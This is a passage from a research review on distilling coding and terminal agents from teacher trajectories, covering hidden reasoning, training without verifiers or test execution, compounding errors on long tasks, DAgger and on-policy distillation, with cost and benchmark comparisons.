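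These results don't show how well imitation works on very long tasks. Raoof and colleagues cut off their trajectories at 32,768 tokens, whereas Erdil and colleagues were already seeing about 100,000 tokens in the newest training tasks in 2025. Training on 100,000 trajectories also didn't produce the best results available at this model size. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, a newer and slightly smaller model, averages 57.8% on the same seven benchmarks, which is better than the teacher. A copier might gain more from waiting for a better open-weight starting model than from collecting more trajectories, though it could do both.

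### The strongest model was the weakest teacher

Raoof and colleagues also gave the same mixture of tasks to five teachers. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the only closed model, was the strongest teacher on these benchmarks, but its student was the worst. That student scored 21.7% on the SWE-bench sample and 3.8% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 28.0% and 8.6% for GLM-4.7's student.

The researchers conclude that the strongest model does not necessarily make the best teacher. Their results for GPT-5.3-Codex support this, but the ranking of the other teachers is less clear. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 are both stronger than GLM-4.7. Their students scored about five points higher than GLM-4.7's student on the SWE-bench sample and slightly lower on the two terminal benchmarks, and the three students' averages are within half a point of each other. The main finding is that GPT-5.3-Codex was an unusually poor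 teacher, and the paper does not explain why.

One possible explanation is hidden reasoning. If the trajectories contained GPT-5.3-Codex's actions but not its reasoning, the student had to learn to imitate decisions without the reasons for them. Missing reasoning hurt students' performance in mathematics, but Raoof and colleagues did not test this for agents, and the other two studies give mixed evidence.

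The Nvidia results show that a trajectory of actions can teach an agent a great deal without a long account of the thinking behind them. Half of that collection came from Qwen3.5-122B with its separate reasoning switched off. Students trained on that half did better than students trained on trajectories that included the reasoning of MiniMax-M2.5, a stronger model. Starting from Qwen3-Coder and using the SWE-agent harness, they scored 60.6% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.3% for the students of MiniMax-M2.5. Ahmad and colleagues suspect that a model needs more extensive training to learn to reason than to learn to act. The results may not carry over to closed models, because a teacher with no hidden reasoning bases its actions on text that the student can see, while a closed model may not.

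An experiment in *SWE-Trail* comes closer to that situation. Li and colleagues gave the teacher written advice drawn from earlier attempts to use while solving the task. A student trained on the resulting trajectories, but tested without the advice, scored lower than one trained on unadvised attempts, by 1.3 points on the multilingual benchmark and 2.8 on SWE-bench Pro. Deleting the advice from the trajectories before training improved one score and lowered the other. Actions based on information the student lacks therefore seem to be somewhat less useful as training data, though the loss was smaller than the six-point gap between the students of GPT-5.3-Codex and GLM-4.7 on the SWE-bench sample.

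Another possible explanation is that a very capable agent goes almost straight to the fault, so its trajectories contain fewer of the searches and corrections from which students appear to learn. Or its style may be too difficult for an 8-billion-parameter model to follow, in which case a larger student would benefit more. The cleanest test would be to take an open-weight teacher that writes out its reasoning and train two otherwise identical students, one on its full trajectories and the other on the same trajectories with the reasoning removed. Neither Raoof and colleagues nor Ahmad and colleagues ran this test. If hidden reasoning is the cause, closed developers already have a partial defence against copying.

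### More data than mathematics, for a similar share

The table sets the two large agent studies beside the s1 mathematics model.

| | s1 | Raoof and colleagues | Ahmad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 1,000 | 100,000 | 207,489 |
| Computing time to train the student | 7 GPU-hours | about 480 GPU-hours | not published |
| Test | AIME 2024 | average of seven agent benchmarks | SWE-bench Verified |
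| Student before and after | 26.7% to 50.0% | 22.8% to 44.8% | 51.6% to 61.7% |
| Teacher | 60.0% | 55.7% | 72.0% |
| Share of distance | 70% | 67% | about 50% |

The agent students closed a similar share of the gap to their teachers as s1 did, but needed at least a hundred times as many examples. Extra examples hardly helped s1, whereas the OpenThoughts-Agent model was still improving as its training set grew from 31,600 to 100,000 examples. One likely reason is that s1 had to learn a single habit, reasoning patiently and checking its work, and pretraining had largely prepared it for that. An agent has to learn what to do in many different situations, and each trajectory covers only a few of them.

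The cost is also higher, but still modest. The 480 GPU-hours (about five hours on 96 chips) would cost roughly $1,000 at $2 an hour. That estimate could be off by a factor of two, because the paper's figures for its smaller runs are inconsistent by about that much. Generating the teacher's trajectories costs more. The filtered trajectories average about 14,700 tokens, so 100,000 of them contain about 1.5 billion. These would cost $22,000 at the $15 per million tokens that Erdil and colleagues assumed for a leading model, though an open-weight model is much cheaper to run.

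This estimate leaves out the cost of rereading the growing history at every step. Li and colleagues recorded about 1.9 billion tokens for their 1,500 trajectories, or 1.3 million each, which evidently includes the rereading. If 100,000 trajectories each used that many tokens, and every token cost the full $15 per million, the bill would be $1.9 million. The actual cost with a closed teacher is probably much lower, because reading tokens costs less than writing them. Even the upper estimate is slightly less than the lowest commercial price for 10,000 training tasks, and it would pay for ten times as many trajectories as tasks.

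The team also spent about 15,000 GPU-hours, or some $30,000, comparing the 95 task sources, at 160 GPU-hours each. That is far more than it spent training the final model. The team published the ranking, so the next copier does not have to repeat the comparison.

### Copying from models that anyone can download

Every teacher in these studies except GPT-5.3-Codex was an open-weight model. The experiments show that a model can learn an agent's skills from recordings of its work, but they hardly test copying a closed frontier model. Unlike someone copying Claude or GPT through an API, someone copying an open-weight model can see all of its reasoning, run it on rented chips and record it indefinitely without being banned.

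The teachers were also weaker than the best models. MiniMax-M2.5 solves 55.4% of SWE-bench Pro according to Ahmad and colleagues, compared with 80.3% for the strongest models that year. It is unknown how much of that 25-point lead a student could acquire through imitation. On the same benchmark, the Nvidia students closed only a third of the gap to a teacher that scored 53.6%, which suggests that copying gets harder as tasks get longer.

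The open-weight teachers came from Z.AI, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba, all of which the American agencies accuse of distilling American models. If the accusations are right, these students may have acquired some of their skill indirectly from Claude or GPT, though nobody has shown this for the particular models used as teachers. Account checks and hidden reasoning can obstruct only the first round of distillation. Once a developer publishes the distilled model's parameters, others can run it and record its trajectories, including its full reasoning.

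## Copying without running the tests

In the Nvidia experiments on recorded trajectories, students did better when failed attempts stayed in the training data. That weakens the third premise of the case for a barrier, that a copier needs environments and verifiers. Two projects from early 2026 tested the premise more directly. A small team at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, trained coding agents on changes that no test had checked. Nvidia then had a teacher attempt about 150,000 repairs without being able to run the code.

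### One teacher, two attempts

The Ai2 method grew out of a shortage of resources. Dettmers (2026), one of its inventors, recalls that the project had 32 GPUs and, for a time, essentially one person working on it. The usual way to make artificial tasks was to insert a bug into working code and run the tests to confirm that something broke. The team lacked the resources for the infrastructure this required, so it skipped the check. It also found that when it gave the teacher only a vague hint about the bug's location, the teacher often reorganised the code instead of fixing the bug. Students learned from those trajectories anyway, so the team stopped inserting bugs.

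Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, describe the resulting procedure, which they call soft-verified generation:

1. The program takes a function from a working codebase and tells the teacher that a certain type of bug is related to it. The type comes from a list of 51 that the team compiled from studies of software faults. Usually no such bug exists.
2. The teacher explores the code from that function, finds something it considers worth changing and edits it. These edits are the first patch, $P_1$. The teacher then judges whether its change fits the prompt, and the program discards the roughly 2% of attempts that do not.
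3. The teacher turns its own trajectory into a synthetic pull request, a written description of the desired change.
4. In a fresh attempt, the teacher gets only that description and the original code, and tries to make the change again. This gives the second patch, $P_2$.
5. The program compares the two patches line by line and computes

$$r = \frac{|P_2 \cap P_1|}{|P_1|},$$

the share of the first patch's changed lines that reappear in the second.

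Suppose the function moves a date in the calendar library forward by a month, and the prompt mentions a bug in the handling of unusual inputs. The teacher notices that 31 January plus one month gives a date that does not exist, and its first patch changes eight lines. The second attempt reproduces six of them, writes the other two differently and adds three lines of comments. The score is $r = 6/8 = 0.75$. The added comments do not lower the score, because the formula divides only by the length of the first patch.

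The score measures how closely the teacher's second patch matches its first. A second patch that solved the problem in a different but equally good way could score 0, while one that repeated a mistake in the first patch would score 1. Shen and colleagues call a trajectory "hard-verified" at $r = 1$, "soft-verified" between 0 and 1, and "unverified" at 0, but the procedure does not require any test to pass, even at $r = 1$.

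The Ai2 method removes the verifier but keeps the environment. The teacher still worked in a container where it could run commands, and the 121 codebases came from SWE-smith, whose developers had already prepared them.

### How much the checking mattered

Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on sets of second attempts, varying the minimum value of $r$ from 0 to 1 and the set size up to 7,400 trajectories. At each size, the trained models' scores on SWE-bench Verified were within 2.9 points of one another. Models trained on first attempts, which have no earlier patch to match, did about as well.

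The experiment rules out a large benefit from checking but not a small one. The team trained three students per setting and warns that this is too few to reliably detect differences below two or three points. Its test for a difference between thresholds gave $p = 0.066$, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. If the thresholds do differ, stricter checking does not seem to be better, since the team describes the unverified trajectories as equal to or better than the verified ones.

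Another weakness is that the experiment compares degrees of overlap with each other, not with real tests. The team defends the overlap score by reporting that it correlates very closely with test results across 1,036 evaluations of various models. That shows the score can rank models correctly on average, but not that it can predict whether a particular patch works.

The closest comparisons with tested data are between different methods. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the teacher and 4,776 trajectories each, a student trained on SWE-smith's test-verified data solved 25.3% of SWE-bench Verified, and one trained on the Ai2 data solved 30.0%. In a comparison with BugPilot, which also relies on tests, an Ai2 student scored 48.5% and BugPilot's scored 49.9%, with the Ai2 student trained on about a tenth fewer examples. For both comparisons, the team used only trajectories with $r = 1$. Tested data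 had no clear advantage, but the methods differed in their tasks as well as their checks, so the results cannot isolate the effect of testing.

The team set no minimum overlap for its final model, SERA-32B. It trained Qwen3-32B on about 25,000 second attempts by a stronger teacher, GLM-4.6. SERA-32B solved 49.5% of SWE-bench Verified with a context window of 32,000 tokens and 54.2% with 64,000. With the smaller window, Qwen3-32B scored 24.4% before this training and the teacher scored 60.8%, so training closed 69% of the gap. The OpenThoughts-Agent model closed 67% of the corresponding gap on its seven benchmarks.

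Dettmers points to the importance of search to explain why wrong or pointless patches can be good training material. His team gave an 8-billion-parameter model 500 examples of a simple exercise, finding a function in the codebase from a summary of it. This made the model almost as good at searching code as the leading models. Editing needed far more examples. A trajectory that ends in a bad patch may still contain a good search, so a model may learn from it, much as student models learned mathematics from solutions with wrong answers.

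Other work supports the idea that the process matters apart from the result. In *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ranked 155,144 trajectories by structure, penalizing habits such as repeatedly opening the same file. All the trajectories had passed their tests, but models trained on the top-ranked ones consistently outperformed models trained on random ones. The survey *Terminal Agents* (2026) adds that keeping only successful attempts can remove the failed installations and dead ends from which a student model would learn to recover.

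### What the savings measure

Shen and colleagues say their method is 26 times cheaper than reinforcement learning and 57 times cheaper than SWE-smith at reaching the same score on SWE-bench Verified.

| Compared with | Score | Its cost | Cost of the Ai2 method at that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkyRL-Agent (reinforcement learning) | 39.4% | $9,202 | $352 |
| SWE-smith (imitation, with tests) | 32.6% | $3,395 | $60 |

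SkyRL-Agent started from the same Qwen model but had no teacher, so it had to discover through its own attempts what the Ai2 student could imitate. The factor of 26 is therefore a small example of the gap in cost between discovering a skill and copying it. It leaves out what Z.AI spent training the teacher, and it applies at a score well below the best agents' scores.

The factor of 57 provides almost no information about the cost of tests, because the team's breakdown of SWE-smith's costs does not include running them. It covers the fees for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, writing the issues and training the student. The saving comes from a cheaper teacher and more effective training examples, and the SWE-smith student also started from an older Qwen model. The $60 buys only about 320 trajectories, fewer than in the smallest run the team reports. Skipping the tests mostly saves engineers' time, which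 neither factor includes.

The cost of the best model is less clear. Shen and colleagues give a total of $2,000, or 40 GPU-days, and Ai2's release announcement, *Open Coding Agents*, gives the 40 GPU-days as the figure for SERA-32B. But the paper's detailed accounts give $1,920 as the cost of matching DeepSWE, a reinforcement-learning model that scored 42.2% and cost $18,360. At the paper's price of about 17 cents per GLM-4.6 trajectory, including training, the 25,000 trajectories used to train SERA-32B would cost about $4,300. Even that would buy only two to about twenty training tasks at the prices most vendors charge.

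The same accounts help estimate what a closed teacher would cost. A typical trajectory took 35 requests, in which the model reread about 749,000 tokens of the trajectory's history, 96% of all tokens billed. Anthropic charged a tenth of the normal input price for that rereading, so one trajectory from Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 41 cents. At that rate, 100,000 trajectories would cost about $41,000, far below the upper estimate of $1.9 million for the OpenThoughts-Agent data. Longer tasks would cost more.

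Doing without tests also widens the choice of code, since a company can generate training data even from private software that has few tests. To simulate this, the team trained students on 8,000 trajectories from a single project, at a cost of about $1,300. At 32,000 tokens, the student scored slightly above its teacher on the web framework Django (52.2% against 51.2%) and the mathematics library Sympy (51.1% against 48.9%), but below it on the documentation tool Sphinx (37.1% against 43.5%). The two leads are within the margin of error, and at 64,000 tokens the teacher was ahead on all three. The team also acknowledges that Qwen's pretraining probably included these public projects, so the results may overstate how well the method works.

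### Removing the reasoning did far more damage

The earlier results did not show whether GPT-5.3-Codex was such a poor teacher because its reasoning was hidden. Shen and colleagues ran a test that helps answer this. They took 4,200 trajectories from GLM-4.5-Air, a smaller open-weight model, and trained one set of students on the full trajectories and another student on only the tool requests. The students that saw the reasoning averaged 41.0% on SWE-bench Verified. The one that did not scored 23.0%, slightly worse than the model before any training. The team reports no spread between runs for that student, but the 18-point gap is far larger than the one or two points of variation it usually saw.

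So a provider may hinder copying much more by concealing its model's reasoning than by keeping its tests secret. Concealing the reasoning does not fully prevent copying, though. In the comparison with BugPilot, the Ai2 student reached 48.5% after learning from 5,319 trajectories by Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model whose maker returns only summaries of its reasoning. The team does not describe how much reasoning those trajectories contained. Nvidia avoided the problem by using a teacher that does not produce separate reasoning.

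### Learning to repair code without running it

Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) also removed most of the environment in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*. They started with more than 180,000 tasks from over 3,500 Python projects. Only 13,500 of the tasks came with a working container, and builders usually discard the rest.

In the first stage, SWE-ZERO, the teacher was Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B. It got a description of the bug, the project's files and a sandbox. The sandbox was the same for every task and had none of the packages the project needed. The teacher could search and edit files but could not run the project. Its instructions also told it not to run Python or write tests, so it had to find the bug and judge its fix by reading the code.

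The teacher sometimes used commands that were not on its list of permitted ones. A program discarded every trajectory that contained such a command, which removed 35% of them. Further filters removed much the same kinds of faulty attempt as in Nvidia's other study. The team kept 300,000 of more than a million trajectories, two for each of 150,000 pull requests. None of the filters checked whether the repair worked.

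The second stage, SWE-HERO, used the tasks that had containers. The teacher attempted each one once, now with full ability to run code and tests, and the team trained the student further on about 13,000 of these trajectories, again keeping the failed attempts.

The 32-billion-parameter student started from Qwen2.5-Coder, which scored 6.2% on SWE-bench Verified. It reached 57.5% after the first stage and 62.2% after the second, compared with 69.6% for the teacher. The gain overstates how much it learned about programming, because small models often fail such tests by mishandling the tools. Dettmers raised an 8-billion-parameter model from 0% to 24% without training, mostly by having the harness correct misspelt function names and unclosed requests.

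A student that skipped the first stage and trained only on the 13,000 trajectories with execution scored 55.7%, nearly as high as the 57.5% from 300,000 trajectories without execution. One trajectory with execution therefore appears to be worth many without it. The first stage helped mainly with languages other than Python, the language of the training data. On the multilingual benchmark, which tests those other languages, the student trained on both stages scored 44.1%, compared with 30.8% for the one that skipped the first.

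Ludwig and colleagues also measured how strong models do when they cannot run code during the test itself.

| Model | Verified, running code | Verified, not running code | Multilingual, running code | Multilingual, not running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 80.2% | 69.5% | 74.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 71.3% | 56.9% | 64.3% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B (teacher) | 69.6% | 59.4% | 54.7% | 44.3% |
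| SWE-HERO-32B (student) | 62.2% | 57.7% | 44.1% | 42.2% |

MiniMax-M2.5 repairs more than two thirds of the faults in SWE-bench Verified by reading the code without running it. Some of this success may come from memory, since the benchmark consists of well-known public projects and OpenAI found a model that recalled details of their history. But the result also suggests that running the code is less essential for short repairs than the usual training methods imply.

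The table also shows that the student is about two points behind its teacher on both benchmarks when neither can run code, but 7.4 points behind on the first and 10.6 on the second when both can. The teacher gains about ten points from running code, while the student gains 4.5 points on the first benchmark and 1.9 on the second. Imitation passed on nearly all of the teacher's ability to read a program and guess the repair, but much less of its ability to use test results. The student had seen only 13,000 examples of using test results, all in Python, so more examples might narrow the gap.

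Verifiers can also help after the student is trained, by choosing among several attempts. SWE-HERO-32B tried each problem 32 times. A single attempt succeeded 60.1% of the time on average, and at least one of the 32 succeeded on 79.8% of problems. Choosing an attempt with the best freely available verifier model, which judges patches without the benchmark's hidden tests, raised the score only to 64.6%. A copier with a better verifier could raise the same student's score by up to 15 more points.

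### When checking pays

Other experiments have found that checks do help, and the student's initial skill may explain some of the disagreement. *Dockerless* (2026) also collected a teacher's trajectories without a working environment, but used them to train a model that already solved about 59% of SWE-bench Verified. Training on all 16,000 trajectories brought no improvement on any of three benchmarks. Training on only the 4,000 rated best by a verifier that reads patches without running them raised the score on SWE-bench Verified to 60.6%, about the same as training on 4,000 trajectories from real environments (60.0%).

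Shen and colleagues similarly suspect that a student first learns to navigate a codebase and turn an intention into an edit, which unchecked trajectories teach well, and that correct code begins to matter once the student has mastered those skills. They could not test this at their scale. The *Dockerless* result fits the idea, but even that student did not need the tests to run, because a verifier that reads code does not need a container.

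How much a check helps should also depend on how often the teacher fails. Let $\pi_T(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the teacher produces trajectory $y$ on task $x$. Supervised fine-tuning on everything the teacher does pushes the student towards $\pi_T$ itself. If the copier keeps only the trajectories that pass a perfect check, and the teacher passes a share $q$ of the time, the student's target becomes

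$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} \pi_T(y \mid x)/q & \text{if } y \text{ passes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The filter makes each successful trajectory $1/q$ times as common, where $q$ is the fraction of tasks the teacher solves. This is a factor of 1.7 for a teacher that solves 60% of its tasks and 20 for one that solves 5%. Without the filter, a student of the 5% teacher would mostly be copying failures.

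Some evidence suggests that students learn better from attempts that have been checked. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) compares training on all of a teacher's attempts with training only on those that passed a verifier. On simpler tasks, students trained on all attempts scored 56.0% and those trained on verified attempts scored 56.4%. On harder tasks, where about half of the attempts passed, the scores were 53.2% and 55.4%, so the verified set did better with half the data, though the margin is no larger than the uncertainty. *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026) selects trajectories either by running checks written for each task or by asking GPT-5.1 whether the attempt succeeded. Running the checks gave better students at every size from 1,000 to 8,000 trajectories, with the largest advantage at the smaller sizes. A copier with only a few thousand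 examples therefore has more reason to check them than one with 300,000.

### The teacher carries the effect of its verifiers

The Ai2 and Nvidia students learned without verifiers, but their teachers almost certainly learned with them. Training on millions of scored attempts changes how often a model makes each choice. For example, it might run the failing test before editing because attempts that began that way passed more often. A student that learns to make the teacher's choices in the same proportions gains the effect of this scoring without being scored itself.

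Ludwig and colleagues do not say how Alibaba trained the teacher model they used. However, the Qwen Team's report on Qwen3-Coder-Next, a later model in the same series, describes reinforcement learning in containers with test scripts. The earlier model and the GLM models that taught SERA were probably trained in a similar way. With an equally strong teacher that had never trained against a verifier, the two teams could have measured how much of the students' skill comes from such training, but neither had one.

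The third premise therefore holds for whoever trains the first strong agent but largely fails for those who copy it. Somebody has to pay for the environments and verifiers once. After that, anyone who can record the agent at work, including its reasoning, can copy much of the skill it learned from them for a few thousand dollars. However, the copies seldom perform much better than the model they imitate.

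These results cover a narrow kind of work. SERA learned from trajectories cut to 32,000 tokens, and most of Nvidia's execution-free trajectories took 10 to 30 turns. The teams tested their student models on short repairs to public code, using a benchmark that has many unfair tests. Shen and colleagues used no other benchmark. They noticed that their model, when connected to Claude Code, kept trying to call a "submit" tool that existed only in its training harness.

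Soft verification also depends on having two patches to compare line by line. Reports and slide decks are harder to compare this way, because two good ones on the same subject may have hardly a sentence in common. Better checks may be worth the expense in office work. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which student models did clearly better when both a program and a model had checked their examples.

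## Where imitation stops and practice is needed

Student models trained on recordings of a teacher have mostly been tried on short repairs. They could fail completely on longer tasks, because a student that goes wrong early has many steps left in which to make more mistakes. Recordings also show only what the teacher can already do, which is a problem for a copier who wants to surpass it. The usual remedy for both problems is practice, which requires training environments.

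### How small errors add up

Robotics researchers studied the problem of long tasks well before language models could use tools. A common way to train a robot is behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning from an expert's recorded actions. Its weakness is that a single bad choice can put the robot in a situation the recordings don't cover, as in the example of the wrong file at step twelve.

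Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each step can cost at most 1, and the student chooses differently from the teacher in a share $\varepsilon$ of the situations that the teacher meets. The chance that the student leaves the teacher's path at some point is then at most $T\varepsilon$. From there it may do badly on every remaining step, which costs at most $T$. Multiplying the two gives

$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + T^2\varepsilon,$$

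where $J$ is the expected total cost. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the worst-case loss grows with the square of the task's length in this way.

Some problems really are that bad. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a student predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. It errs with probability $\varepsilon$ when the previous item is correct. When it has to work from its own predictions, the expected number of mistakes is

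$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

At an error rate of 1%, that comes to 3.9 mistakes in 30 steps and 66 in 180 steps, so a sequence six times as long produces about 17 times as many mistakes.

An agent's task usually passes or fails as a whole, so one error the agent can't undo is enough to fail it. If the chance of such an error is 1% at each step, the agent completes a 30-step task with probability $0.99^{30}$, or 74%, and a 180-step task with probability $0.99^{180}$, or 16%. Most of the trajectories that Nvidia recorded without running code had at most 30 turns, whereas writing a whole program can easily take 180.

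Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The student first learns from recordings of the teacher. It then attempts the task itself, and the teacher says what it would have done in each situation the student reaches. These answers are added to the training set, the student retrains on all the data, and the cycle repeats. The student's extra loss over $T$ steps, compared with the teacher's, is now at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is how often the student disagrees with the teacher in the situations the student reaches, and $u$ is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the teacher takes over afterwards.

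If the teacher can undo any mistake within three steps, $u$ is about 3. For 180 steps and a 1% error rate, the bound falls from 324, which is more than the number of steps in the task, to 5.4. If a mistake is irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file, $u$ can be as large as $T$, in which case the bound is no better than before.

### Why long recordings may be enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that quadratic growth is not inevitable. The older analysis counts disagreements one step at a time. Foster and his co-authors analysed the loss that developers of language models actually use, which adds up the log-probabilities over a whole trajectory. A long trajectory contains more of the teacher's decisions than a short one, so the student can learn more from it. For a teacher that always does the same thing in the same situation,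 and a student that uses one set of parameters at every step, they prove that

$$J(\text{teacher}) - J(\text{student}) \lesssim \frac{R \log|\Pi|}{n},$$

leaving out a constant factor. Here $J$ is the expected reward instead of the cost, $R$ is the largest total reward a trajectory can earn, $|\Pi|$ is the number of different behaviours the student could represent, and $n$ is the number of recordings. The length of the task does not appear. For a pass-or-fail task, $R$ is 1.

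The 74% and 16% figures assume the same error rate at both lengths. But a 180-step recording contains six times as many decisions to learn from as a 30-step one. If a student trained on 180-step recordings therefore made unrecoverable errors a sixth as often, it would complete the 180-step task with probability $(1-0.01/6)^{180}$, which is again 74%.

Foster and colleagues tested the result on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. The student's shortfall did not grow as the task got longer, and in the Atari game it shrank slightly. In simplified experiments with text generation, length also made little difference, though the results were less clear-cut.

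The proof depends on conditions that copies of agents often fail to meet. The student must be able to represent the teacher's behaviour exactly, which a 32-billion-parameter student of a much larger model probably cannot do. Language models also choose their tokens partly at random, and with such teachers the quadratic growth can return when the total reward grows with task length. The recordings must be as long as the tasks, but SERA and the OpenThoughts-Agent model learned from trajectories of at most about 32,000 tokens, so the theorem does not cover tasks several times that long.

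Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, having the teacher correct the student's attempts cannot work better than training the student on recordings. They still expect corrections to help in practice, partly because the student then explores situations missing from the recordings.

### A thousand recordings of very long work

*MINDFORGE* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest test of imitation so far. In each task, an agent must rebuild a command-line program from scratch, given only the program's documentation and a compiled copy that the agent can run but not read. The agent has to work out what the program does, design and write a replacement, and find and fix its own bugs.

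The team started with 2,235 open-source projects and had agents select and compile suitable ones. To check a build, they compiled the program again in a clean container and required both copies to give identical output. They had GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, attempt 562 of the programs. This produced 1,001 trajectories averaging 181.6 turns and 177,000 tokens. The team kept attempts that ended properly and produced a program that compiled, but did not filter them by test results because there was no clear threshold for success.

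The student, Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6-27B, trained on the 973 trajectories that fitted its limit of 256,000 tokens. Chen and his co-authors tested it on ProgramBench, a set of 200 such tasks built from programs that were not in the training data. Training raised the average share of hidden tests it passed from 37.98% to 49.51%. The teacher passed 64.60%, so the student closed 43% of the gap. SERA closed 69% of its gap on short repairs, though it started from a weaker model and faced a different test.

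The student also improved on seven benchmarks of other kinds of software work. It rose from 45.41% to 51.34% on SWE-bench Pro, and from 1.76% to 15.92% on DeepSWE, which has long engineering tasks. Imitation evidently doesn't break down at 180 turns. But ProgramBench gives partial credit, and a mistake in one feature may make the program fail only the tests for that feature. Almost no model finishes one of these programs completely. GPT-5.5, for instance, fully solves fewer than 1% of them.

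Some of the gain may come from working longer, which the student seems to have learned better than working efficiently. After training, it took 736 turns per program, up from 344, and used nearly six times as many tokens. The teacher averaged 369 turns on its training tasks, and GPT-5.5 took only 49 turns on ProgramBench and scored 56.50%.

Their counts of failed commands show how often agents recover from errors. About 7% of the teacher's commands failed, or some thirteen per attempt. If every failure had been fatal, it would have completed about one attempt in a million. After training, the student's failure rate fell from 11.0% to 9.4%, even though it issued twice as many commands. The student also changed its code straight after dealing with a failure 49% of the time, up from 32%, compared with 64% for the teacher.

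The student probably learned some of this from the recordings. In 736 of the 1,001 trajectories the teacher hit a visible failure, and in 85% of those it then fixed a bug. A student that copies such a trajectory sees how to recover, but only from the kinds of mistakes the teacher makes.

Recovering from errors matters more as tasks get longer. The table shows the agent's chance of finishing if it can undo some of its errors, leaving fatal errors in fewer than 1% of its steps.

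| Chance of a fatal error per step | 30 steps | 180 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (no recovery) | 74% | 16% |
| 0.5% (half of errors undone) | 86% | 41% |
| 0.1% (nine in ten undone) | 97% | 84% |

A failed command produces an error message, but an agent that misreads the documentation gets no such warning and may build on the mistake for a hundred turns. Counts of failed commands therefore probably overstate how well agents recover from mistakes in general.

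### Letting the teacher mark the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation applies the idea behind DAgger to language models. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares ordinary distillation to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. Reinforcement learning resembles playing without a teacher and hearing only who won. In on-policy distillation, the student plays its own games and the teacher grades each move.

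The student first writes a complete or partial attempt. The teacher then reads it and computes the probability it would have given to each token $y_t$ in the same context $s_t$. The weight of the token in training is

$$a_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 1%, the weight is −3.9 and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 60%, the weight is +0.18. When the two models agree completely, every weight is zero.

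In DeepSeek's version of reinforcement learning, all the tokens of an attempt share one score. Here the teacher model scores each token separately. If a student repairing the calendar library opens the wrong file at step twelve, the teacher will probably rate that command as unlikely, but not the reasonable commands that follow from it. In one example from Thinking Machines, the teacher heavily penalised the phrases that led the student astray, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable by then.

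On-policy distillation can save a lot of computing time. Thinking Machines cites results from Alibaba's Qwen team, which raised an 8-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 67.6% with 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, or to 74.4% with 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use the method. It seems to work only if the student and teacher reason in compatible ways and the teacher has something new to teach.

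This method requires more access to the teacher than learning from recordings does, because the teacher has to supply probabilities for text that another model wrote. Logs of a commercial agent's work do not contain these probabilities. It also helps if the two models use the same tokenizer. In practice, these conditions favour open-weight teachers.

With a closed teacher, the copier can fall back on DAgger, which needs only the teacher's next action from the point the student has reached. The copier can put the teacher there by restoring a saved copy of the container. According to *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026), repeating all the earlier actions also works, and Chen and his co-authors used that method to continue recordings interrupted by a technical failure.

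On-policy distillation of an agent also needs a working environment throughout training. *TurnOPD* (2026) explains that the student's early actions change what the environment returns later, and so change the situations in which the teacher has to judge the student. The copier therefore needs containers in which the student can make thousands of attempts, as in reinforcement learning.

It does not need a verifier, because the teacher's probabilities take the place of a score. The teacher can also score an unfinished attempt. This helps a copier that has many containers but few good tests, though *Teacher-Student Gaps Are Not Enough* (2026) argues for also using the task's outcome to decide how much weight each turn should get.

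Long tasks also make imitation harder. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues) found that the longer a student's attempt runs, the further it drifts from what the teacher would write. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) reports that in agent tasks the teacher assigns steadily lower probability to the student's text as the trajectory goes on, and that longer training does not fix this. The teacher may then be judging situations that it would never have reached and handles badly itself. DAgger's guarantee fails in such situations because it assumes the teacher can recover from the student's mistakes.

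One remedy is to let the teacher take some of the turns early in training, which keeps the student's attempts closer to familiar situations, and then gradually reduce the teacher's share. Ross and his co-authors included an almost identical option in DAgger, because early students make so many mistakes that they visit situations a better student will never see. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) instead varies how much the training relies on the teacher from turn to turn. Such methods reduce the number of useless corrections, but each corrected attempt still has to run in an environment.

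### The teacher's ceiling

The theory of imitation measures a student by how far it falls short of its teacher, even if the teacher is poor. Supervised fine-tuning on recordings reaches its minimum loss when the student behaves exactly as the teacher does. On-policy distillation stops at the same point, because every $a_t$ is then zero.

The teacher's ability mostly limits the student's, with some exceptions. A copier who filters out the teacher's failed attempts can train a student that succeeds more often than the teacher, but only on tasks that the teacher sometimes solves. A student can also beat its teacher through luck or because it knows something the teacher does not. The *MINDFORGE* student beat its teacher on 36 of the 200 programs, each tested once, but lost on 163.

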